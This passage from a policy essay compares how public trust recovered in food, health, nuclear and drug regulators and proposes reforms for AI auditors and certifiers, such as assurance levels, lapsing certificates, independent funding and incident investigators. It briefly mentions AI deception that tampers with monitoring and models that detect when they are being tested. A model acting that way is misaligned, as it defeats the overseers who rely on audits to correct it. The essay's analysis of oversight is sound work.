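| January–March 2026 | Trust it to do its job | People with some knowledge of it | 60–62% |

The first two figures come from Just Food and Hansard (2002). The 2009 and 2010 figures come from Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010), and the last two come from the Food Standards Agency's *Public Attitudes Tracker* (2020) and *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026).

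The table covers several surveys, and differences in their questions probably explain much of the apparent collapse in trust during the 2000s and the recovery that followed. The Food Standards Agency asked about trust in an annual survey until 2008, then moved the question to a quarterly one, where the results were lower. Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, reviewed the method and pointed to the answer scales. People rated their confidence in words, from "very confident" to "not at all confident", but their trust in numbers between two extremes. Atkinson also thought that wording, question order and the scale probably explained why trust had fallen to 44% and returned to 50% within months. The agency says its main survey since 2020 can't be compared with the earlier ones either.

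The government admitted in 2002 that it had no comparable surveys of trust in the old ministry from before the agency existed, so the size of the recovery is unknown.

Other evidence does suggest that people became less worried about food. The share concerned about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002, according to Just Food. It was 16% in March 2010 and 12% in November 2019, though these figures come from a different survey. After the agency's first five years, Krebs wrote in Science in Parliament that in 2003, seven years after Dorrell's announcement, a Norwegian study had found more confidence in food safety in Britain than in the other countries it compared.

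The agency was not the only reason trust recovered. New BSE cases fell from a peak of about 37,000 in 1992 to about 1,400 in 2000, so people had good reason to worry less whoever was in charge. People also have to eat, and the Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* observes that consumers have little choice but to trust a food system too complex for them to check. Knowles and Richards describe the public's position on AI in the same way.

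The agency was independent of ministers but was still suspected of bias. A fifth-anniversary review led by Baroness Dean was mostly favourable, but found that the agency's support for genetically modified food and criticism of organic food had reduced confidence in it, according to The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review*. The newspaper had long attacked the agency on both subjects. More recently, the Food Standards Agency's *FSA Strategy* (2026) reported that trust was recovering slightly after earlier declines.

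Some foreign regulators took longer to convince than British shoppers. France kept its ban on British beef until October 2002, more than three years after the EU allowed exports to resume.

### Three explanations for the CDC's losses

The CDC advises Americans on infectious diseases and vaccines. At the start of the pandemic in 2020, 85% of adults, including 90% of Republicans, trusted it to provide reliable information, according to *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF found that overall trust had fallen to 57% by July 2025. Among Republicans, trust had fallen to 40% by September 2023, then rose somewhat after Donald Trump's re-election.

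Changes in the CDC's advice may be one reason people lost trust in it. The agency at first told healthy people that they did not need masks, then recommended masks in April 2020. In May 2021 it said that vaccinated people could stop wearing them in most indoor places, and in July it partly reversed this as a more infectious variant spread. An agency has to revise its advice about a new virus as evidence comes in, but people who remember a confident first statement may count each revision as a mistake.

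But Democrats heard the same reversals, and KFF found that their trust remained high throughout Joe Biden's presidency. Changed advice therefore can't explain the Republican decline by itself. It may still have contributed, perhaps by giving Republicans an argument against an agency that their politicians were already attacking. These polls can't separate the effect of the changed advice from that of the political fight, because everyone experienced both at the same time.

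A second series of polls, from Harvard, suggests that changes in advice mattered less to trust after 2021. PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* reports that overall trust stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, although the CDC was still revising its advice. In March 2024, for example, it dropped its recommendation that people with Covid isolate for five days.

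Then trust fell sharply. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. He dismissed the CDC's entire panel of vaccine advisers that June, and the White House dismissed the CDC's director in August. In January 2026 the government reduced the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. The table compares results from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) with those from a January poll described by KFF (2026).

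| Share who trust the CDC | Harvard, 2025 | Harvard, spring 2026 | KFF, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | 55% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | 46% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | 43% |
| All adults | about 75% | 50% | 47% |

The earlier calculation for confidence in the government on AI also applies to trust in the CDC. Suppose the new leadership lowered trust among Democrats by as many points as it raised trust among Republicans. If p is this partisan effect and c is the fall common to both parties, then c + p = 58 and c − p = −4, so p is 31 points and c is 27. The assumption is crude, since Democrats' trust had much further to fall than Republicans' had to rise. But independents' trust fell by 30 points, which is close to the estimate for c. The partisan effect was more than twice as large as the common one in the AI surveys, but the two are nearly equal here.

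A shift in support from one party to the other therefore doesn't fully explain the CDC's recent loss of trust. The timing and size of the loss suggest that political control was the main cause, although the polls can't show which decision did the most damage. The shift between parties had begun before the steepest fall. KFF found that between 2023 and 2025, trust in the CDC's vaccine information rose by 11 points among Republicans and fell by 18 among Democrats. Only three in ten people thought the federal health agencies could act without outside influence.

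Harvard and KFF found similar overall trust in the CDC, but 67% of Republicans trusted it in Harvard's poll and only 43% in KFF's. Harvard asked about the CDC's health recommendations and KFF about its vaccine information, so a Republican who liked the new leadership but still doubted vaccines could have answered yes to one and no to the other. The margins of error are too small to explain the gap. Harvard surveyed about 2,200 adults (Scientific American, 2026) and KFF surveyed 1,426 (CIDRAP, *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*). KFF's long-term trend also needs some caution because the wording changed over time, as Hamel and Kearney (2026) note in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust*.

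Some doctors and state officials also stopped relying on the CDC's advice. In September 2025 four western states formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations, and the American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a childhood schedule that differs from the CDC's. If these doctors and officials are right about the science, Democrats had good reason to lose trust in the CDC, and the small rise in trust among Republicans was unwarranted.

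### A new nuclear regulator in Japan

When an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator. In September 2012 Japan abolished the agency and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission that brought in stricter standards the following year.

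Japan had now separated nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, as Britain had done with food. Japan's 54 reactors had produced about 30% of its electricity, according to ERIA, an economic research institute. They had to meet the new standards before they could run again, and only nine had restarted by March 2021.

The new regulator's approval wasn't enough to win public support for restarting nuclear plants. In a survey for the financial year 2019, only 17.6% chose the statement that they would approve of restarts once a plant had met the new standards, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. A further 26.6% thought restarts were necessary for a stable electricity supply, while 50.3% said the public had not yet accepted them. In a later survey, also reported by the Forum, 18.3% wanted nuclear power at or above its level before the accident, and 39.8% wanted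 to use it for the time being but phase it out.

These are indirect measures, since none of the questions was about trust in the regulator. People could think it competent and still oppose restarts because of radioactive waste or doubts about evacuation plans, or want restarts for cheaper electricity without trusting it. But the figures come from the nuclear industry's own forum, which had no reason to make support look weak.

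In 2021, more than eight years after the new regulator was set up, JAERO, which runs the surveys, reported that opposition to reactor restarts had been decreasing for five years.

Some judges also doubted the regulator's decisions. In March 2016 a court in Otsu ordered two reactors at the Takahama plant to stop, although the regulator had approved both. A higher court lifted the order a year later. The regulator first formally refused a restart in November 2024, when it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because of a possible active fault beneath it. Slovic's participants valued the power to close a plant, but for its first twelve years the only evidence of strictness Japan's regulator could offer was long delays and demands for changes.

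### How thalidomide made the FDA's reputation

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, reviewed the application. Under the law at the time, the application would take effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and sent the application back. The company resubmitted it several times and complained to her superiors, but she kept asking for better data. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

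The drug harmed thousands of children in other countries. At least 17 children in the United States also had deformities, because the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely supervised trials.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, calls Kelsey's refusal "the most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation, in Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010). Congress strengthened the agency within months and required companies to prove that new drugs worked. It had also given the FDA new powers after a poisonous medicine killed over 100 patients in 1937. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* explains that Carpenter thinks the agency's reputation mattered more than the tragedies, and that he rejects the idea that disasters create strong regulators. The British case supports him, since the agriculture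 ministry also had a disaster but lost its responsibility for food safety.

*Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the historical scholarship in Carpenter's book but finds it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. An agency's reputation is also hard to measure separately from its power, so almost any success can be attributed to a good reputation in hindsight.

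The FDA had an unusual advantage in 1962, because Americans could see what thalidomide had done in countries that approved it. If every country had refused the drug, Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, would have been just as careful, but hardly anyone would have heard of her. Luck also played a part, because she had objected to the application before anyone knew the drug caused deformities.

A reputation for refusing bad drugs can make a regulator too cautious. Patients harmed by an approved drug are easy to identify, but those who die waiting for a useful one usually aren't. In the 1980s people with AIDS protested outside the FDA to demand faster access to treatments. Carpenter said in 2010 that the public still trusted the agency on the whole, though less than before. In 2025 KFF found that fewer than half of the public had confidence in the FDA and CDC to carry out their core responsibilities.

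### When to apologise and when to deny

A body that has failed has to say something about it. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested two possible responses on 200 business students, who watched a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter had heard that the applicant once filed a return that understated a client's income. Half the students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and half that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised, taking responsibility and promising it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

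Apologizing generally worked better than denial when she was accused of incompetence, while denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The type of accusation changed which response worked better for the students' opinion of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but made no reliable difference to which worked better for their opinion of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

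Kim and colleagues explain the result by what people infer from a single act. Because even competent people sometimes fail, observers conclude little about ability from one failure, and they take an apology as a sign that the person will do better. But they assume that only dishonest people cheat, so they take one dishonest act as evidence of bad character, and an apology as confirmation.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The same pattern held, though trust was lower when the ruling contradicted what she had said. But when the ruling found her guilty of deliberately misfiling the return, students rated her almost no worse on most measures for having lied about it. Kim and colleagues warn that this rewards false denials. In the first experiment, neither response fully repaired the damage, judging by a pilot study with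 71 other students.

Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that silence worked about as badly as denial after a failure of competence, and about as badly as apology after a failure of integrity. An evaluator that can't answer an accusation because of a confidentiality agreement would be in this position.

### Do institutions work like job applicants?

Some evidence suggests that these results apply to organisations. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six ways for companies to win back customers after failures of competence and integrity, and found apology and denial the most effective. This may not hold for public bodies, because people can't switch to a different nuclear regulator as unhappy customers can switch companies.

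The CDC's case is a rough test of whether apologising for incompetence restores trust. In August 2022 its director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted that the agency had made serious public mistakes in testing, data and communication, and announced a reorganisation. The experiments suggest this was the right response, but Harvard's overall figure for trust in the agency hardly moved, and 13 months later only 40% of Republicans trusted it in KFF's poll. The apology may have prevented a larger fall, but trust did not visibly recover. Unlike Kim's students, who had no opinion of the applicant before the interview, most Americans had settled views of the CDC by 2022.

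It is also harder to tell incompetence from dishonesty in an institution than in an experiment. Kim and colleagues could tell students whether the applicant was accused of filing the same incorrect tax return through incompetence or dishonesty. With BSE, the government could plead scientific misjudgement while the public saw a betrayal, and the Phillips report offered support for both views. AISI faces a milder version of this problem. The experiments suggest that its candour about its own incident should help with people who see a failure of competence, but those who see recklessness may take it as a confession.

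A public body that denies wrongdoing also takes a larger risk than a job applicant who does so, because a parliament or court can demand its records years later. But a government can abolish a public body and start again, an option no applicant has. Krebs could condemn the secrecy over BSE without admitting fault, because his agency had not existed at the time.

### What the recoveries had in common

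The Food Standards Agency and the FDA were both visibly independent. The Food Standards Agency could publish advice that ministers disliked, and Kelsey resisted a drug company for more than a year with the FDA's support. The CDC lost trust as its independence became more doubtful. People could also see some of the reasons for the Food Standards Agency's and the FDA's decisions. NIST kept its standing with other authorities in December 2026 partly because outside cryptographers had published the estimate behind their reassurance.

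Japan's nuclear regulator does not fit this pattern well. It was independent by law and kept most reactors closed for years, but public acceptance of restarts grew slowly. Independence may be necessary but not enough, or people may need to see it used in a decision as clear as Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide.

Trust may instead return mainly because the danger fades, whatever the regulator does, and this explanation fits the cases about as well. BSE had almost disappeared from British herds within a decade of its peak, and thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. But Fukushima still has abandoned towns and damaged reactors, and Americans kept arguing about Covid vaccines long after the emergency had ended. If so, Slovic's finding that bad news outweighs good news would matter less over time because the bad news had stopped.

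Four cases are too few to decide between these explanations. They differ in country, decade, hazard and type of body, and even five yes-or-no differences would allow 32 combinations. The four are also not a fair sample, because they are famous for how they ended. If ten governments call an uncertain risk remote and one turns out to be wrong, that one faces a public inquiry. The other nine may have hidden just as much uncertainty and kept the public's trust.

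## What could keep trust in AI certifiers in line with their competence?

A certifier can sometimes hide its uncertainty and keep the public's trust, so good intentions won't reliably keep trust in line with competence. A reform can help by making certifiers more reliable or by making their reliability easier to see. A reform that only makes people feel safer does harm, because they will rely more on a certifier that is no more reliable.

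### Checks that comfort more than they find out

The accounting scholar Michael Power described this danger in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Power argued that auditors often examined an organisation's procedures and records instead of its work, and that organisations responded by producing whatever auditors could check. The audit became a ritual that comforted outsiders, and when it failed to prevent a scandal, people usually called for more auditing.

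Power interpreted a trend and did not measure how often audits miss problems, but an early attempt to audit AI went much as he would have predicted. A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an outside audit and publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the audit covers only bias by race and gender. The Ada Lovelace Institute could find only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit. It also criticised the law for letting companies keep using tools that the audit found to be biased.

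The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses the New York law to warn that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the article, warns in the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". An audit avoids this only if it can produce a bad result and that result would have consequences.

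### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that shows how much an audit could have found. Some of these researchers work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in the audits they recommend.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors test the model from outside, with and without the filters that block dangerous answers, and interview key staff. They take most of what the company tells them on trust. They could discover that a model writes working attack code, but would miss a secret training run or an ability that takes skill to bring out.

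An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months at least. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of its release decisions and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. AISI could not fully complete this last check for the safeguards on GPT-5.5. The audit should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in areas the auditors did not sample.

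At AAL-3 (high assurance), auditors stay for years and may examine anything, including the inner workings of every model. They monitor the company continuously and track its use of computing power so they can detect undisclosed training. They could still miss a deception that tampered with the monitoring.

Auditors at AAL-4 (very high assurance) assume that the company is determined to cheat. Several independent teams inspect its buildings at short notice, test its hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control, and think such audits might one day verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

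| Level | What the auditors rely on | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 per audit | Already |
| AAL-2 | Mostly their own evidence, from samples | $1 million or more per audit | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Continuous access to everything relevant | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
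| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold up against deliberate cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very uncertain, and the last two dates depended on large investments being made soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced.

The scale addresses the tendency to treat every published verdict as approval. Financial auditors already distinguish between levels of assurance, but their readers are professionals. The public could easily take a higher level of assurance to mean a safer system, even though an auditor might be highly certain that a model is dangerous. Pfeuffer's participants placed more trust in products with better grades, even though the grades were random.

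The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a more basic objection. The higher levels differ from the lower ones mainly in how much auditors can see, and an auditor who sees more may not understand more. AI companies and outside evaluators both told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. Mother Jones reports that after METR's investigation at OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt admitted he lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents were doing together. Brundage and colleagues describe what each level can detect but not how often it would succeed, and the value of a pass depends on that success rate.

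Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that embedded evaluators use their access to test specific safety claims made by the developer. They would try to verify or disprove each claim and publish the result. Specific claims help because everyone can agree beforehand what would count against them. This approach doesn't address dangers the developer has made no claim about.

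### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues also want every certificate to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safeguards and how people can use it. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for day-to-day behaviour.

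A certificate should also state what the certifier did not test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Such a certificate might state that the certifier spent three weeks testing version 3.1's ability to help with cyberattacks. It would also state that the certifier did not test biological risks or long unsupervised tasks, and that the certificate lapses if the developer changes the filters or gives the model new tools.

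To deal with capability shifts, a certificate must also lapse when its test becomes outdated, even if the certified model hasn't changed. A certificate based on METR's tasks, for example, could have excluded, from the start, models with time horizons above 16 hours. Trust would then fall when the evidence weakened, even without a failure, as the Beta calculation implies it should.

A fixed expiry date is a simpler safeguard. If a shift happens at a random moment, an outdated certificate remains valid for half its term on average. That is two and a half years for the EU's longest certificates, which last five years, and about six weeks for a three-month certificate. But renewing a certificate every three months would require four AAL-1 audits a year, which would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million per model. If each audit took six weeks, they would occupy a team of auditors for nearly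 half the year.

The main difficulty is deciding how large a change in capability should trigger a new check, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. People will stop paying attention to certificates that lapse after every small update, but certificates that lapse too rarely will be out of date. A safe model could also lose trust while it waits for a new check, because people trust an unlabelled system less when they have seen a labelled one.

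The evidence for this proposal comes mostly from analogies with other industries. Organisations certified for information security must keep their controls working, and aviation companies must seek an amended approval if they change so much that they no longer meet the original one. Neither industry changes its products as often as AI developers do. Lapsing certificates would probably help hospitals and insurers most, since they can look up whether a certificate is still valid. A member of the public who sees a mark on a product may never learn that it has expired.

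### Auditors the company neither chooses nor pays

The best evidence on funding comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly chose half of 473 plants to receive a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency made unannounced visits to check 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

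Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new one cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, responded by polluting less.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show whether the fund, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Gujarat could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas AI evaluators mostly need the developer's permission to test a model. Even if a central fund paid them, AI evaluators would still depend on developers for access unless they had a legal right to it.

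Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding, including insurers, a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. Cost should not be a serious obstacle. Continuous audits of ten developers at $5 million each would cost $50 million a year, less than the funding commitments METR alone received over six months in 2026.

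The industry's proposal is more modest. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would let a company pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. It would also bar evaluators from having other significant business with the company. Accenture's agreement to promote Anthropic's tools seems to fail the second condition. Gujarat's experience suggests that the first condition is too weak, because an auditor can want next year's contract even if this year's fee is fixed.

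Outside funding would bring its own biases. A government fund is open to political pressure, and donors may have strong views about AI. Insurers want accurate estimates, but mainly of the harms they cover. Outside funding would also do little to help an honest evaluator whose tests are out of date. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, already had instruments that worked and needed a reason to report the readings truthfully.

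### Who checks the evaluators?

Gujarat also shows that licensing is not enough. Its regulator already recertified auditors every two years, limited how long they could work for the same plant and could decertify those who cheated. These rules had not prevented widespread false reports.

Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger overseer, modelled on the accounting board that Congress created after Enron. It would accredit evaluators, fine them for serious violations and withdraw accreditation from those that failed. Several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing, to limit the influence of any one government or industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would put accreditation and funding under one independent body.

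An overseer could have a second evaluator repeat some audits with the same access. This would expose carelessness and dishonesty. But if a capability shift had made the test outdated, two evaluators using it would probably reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement could be falsely reassuring.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could solve this problem, in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the overseer could give evaluators a mix of ordinary models and models with a dangerous behaviour planted in them. By the Beta formula, an evaluator that found nine of ten planted flaws would have an expected detection rate of 10/12, or 83%. If it found only three of ten after a capability shift, its expected rate would be 4/12, or 33%. Detecting such a drop from ordinary pass rates might take thousands of checks.

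Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that nobody designed, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one. Creating realistic flaws would also require developers' help. But testing evaluators on planted flaws measures their competence directly, whereas a licence often shows only that an evaluator has the right staff and procedures.

Licensing could also make trust less warranted. It could protect a discredited evaluator, as official recognition protected the rating agencies. That risk is greater if, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on testing the safety of leading models. A government might also license only the evaluators whose conclusions it liked. The overseer would therefore need to publish its criteria and the results of its trials.

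### Certifying results instead of tests

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that certifiers should look at what AI systems do for people in real use. They compared ten laws, standards, labels and other instruments and found that none required evidence that a system benefits anyone, so a company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's rules for high-risk AI with a product that is of no use to people.

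One proposal is a certification scheme with several tiers, run by a body independent of the industry. It would cover the whole deployed system, including the staff who use it and the organisation's rules, and would produce results that buyers could compare. The lowest tier would rely on evidence many companies already have. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes, much as medicine gives more weight to randomised trials than to expert opinion. For hiring software, a certifier might examine whether employers found better staff and treated applicants more fairly.

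Checking models in ordinary use addresses the gap between tests and real behaviour because there is no test for the model to detect, just as there was none for Volkswagen's cars to detect on the road.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to precedents in other fields. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, awards four levels of certificate without requiring perfection in any one area. SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customer data, spread because large buyers demanded it, not because of a law. These cases show that businesses will adopt voluntary certificates, but not that the certificates are accurate. In a survey of 56 venture capital investors that the paper cites, 73% thought companies with better AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. Investors who can't assess the risk well themselves would have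 little choice but to rely on the certificate, even if it were wrong.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that leading developers already have the evidence for such a scheme, in the form of test results, monitoring logs and incident records. But elsewhere they argue that tests before release are weak evidence of real outcomes and that monitoring after release is largely absent. The lowest tier would therefore depend on much of the evidence they consider inadequate. They answer the objection that safety rules should come from law by arguing that certification can start sooner and add to the law later. In June 2026, Connecticut created a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet objectives set by the state.

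Time is a greater problem. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the best models at the end of a year-long study will have horizons eight times as long as those at the start. Good average results also reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster, and nobody should wait for real-world evidence on whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Outcome-based certificates therefore suit hiring or diagnostic software better than they suit the most capable new models, and they can't cover models that only their developer uses.

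### Investigators with a right to publish

Rare disasters and near misses need a different kind of check. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes separately from the FAA, which certified the aircraft. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but does not write the rules. AI has no equivalent, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, compulsory way to report AI failures. OpenAI set the terms for METR's six days at the company.

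The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for embedded evaluators to examine serious incidents. That would be an improvement, but an evaluator that had cleared the model involved would be investigating its own mistake. A separate investigator with a legal right to records and interviews would avoid this conflict of interest. It could also publish findings that embarrassed the developer, the certifier or the government.

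Investigations would let people score certifiers fairly. Suppose 10% of a certifier's verdicts are wrong, but only half of those errors come to light. People who count only the known errors will think the certifier is wrong 5% of the time. An investigator who traced more incidents back to the original check would bring that estimate closer to 10%. Trust would probably fall, but it would better match the certifier's competence.

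The Cato Institute, discussing the White House's unpublished framework for testing models, similarly argues that if an outside reviewer says publicly whether a developer's safety claims are sound, businesses can tell whether a later failure came from the model or from how they used it. A secret review can't help them do this. But a detailed public report could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and companies might hide incidents to avoid one. The investigator could withhold technical details until developers had fixed the weakness, and the law could punish failure to report. Neither measure would help if the first serious incident after a capability shift were catastrophic.

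### Should a certifier admit that its tests have run out?

A certifier whose tests can no longer adequately assess the most capable models risks losing trust now if it says so. If it stays silent, it may lose more trust later, when one of its certificates proves wrong.

The closest experiment is about vaccines. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, and the rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then read that, according to the best new research, the figure was closer to 40%.

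At first, the two groups' trust in the representative differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. The new research lowered trust in both groups, but more in the group that had heard the confident announcement, which ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the other.

These results suggest when candour pays. Let c be the trust a certifier loses at once by admitting the problem, p the chance that a failure later comes to light, and d the extra trust it would then lose for having kept silent. Candour protects its reputation if

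c < p × d

With the experiment's figures of 0.01 for c and 0.34 for d, candour benefits a certifier if the chance of exposure is above about 3%. But the 95% confidence interval for c ran from about −0.20 to +0.22, so candour could cause a real immediate loss. If c were 0.2, candour would benefit the certifier only if the chance of exposure were above 59%. A certifier that expected nobody to notice its failures would then have a selfish reason to say nothing. Independent investigators would weaken that reason by raising the chance of exposure.

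The experiment probably somewhat overstates the benefit of candour. The figure of 40% was 20 points below the confident estimate but only 10 below the bottom of the cautious speaker's range, so the cautious speaker was also less wrong. The confident speaker also promised an end to restrictions, while the cautious one only hoped for it. Participants judged an imaginary announcement in one sitting, and 71% of them were women.

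Other research is mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an uncertain announcement about a vaccine reduced trust, perhaps because it was vaguer and gave people little information. They also cite studies in which patients had less confidence in doctors who expressed uncertainty. But after a wrong forecast, investors found financial forecasters less trustworthy if they had not acknowledged uncertainty. For geological forecasts, there was no evidence that acknowledging uncertainty affected trust.

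An evaluator that has reached its measurement ceiling can't give an upper limit, so it is in a harder position than the cautious speaker in the vaccine experiment. To avoid sounding as vague as the earlier vaccine announcement, it could say what it can still measure, which certificates no longer apply and when it expects to have a new test. It should also use plain language. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% felt that important information was missing. They were explaining their own attitudes afterwards, so their answers do not prove what caused their scepticism.

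The formula also accounts only for the certifier's reputation. The certifier's silence harms everyone who relies on it, because they go on trusting it more than the evidence supports. In the earlier Beta example, an honest announcement should lower people's trust in the certifier's verdicts on new models by about 12 points. If their trust didn't fall at all, they would not have understood the announcement.

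Admitting that a test is outdated is harder for a certifier whose competitors stay silent, because it may lose work to them even if their tests are just as outdated. A rule requiring certifiers to state the limits of their test on every certificate, and to let the certificate lapse when a model exceeds those limits, would take the decision away from individual certifiers. The Food Standards Agency bound itself in a similar way by promising to say when it was uncertain. AEF-1 already requires evaluators that adopt it to disclose the conditions they worked under, so also requiring them to state what their tests can no longer measure would be a modest addition.
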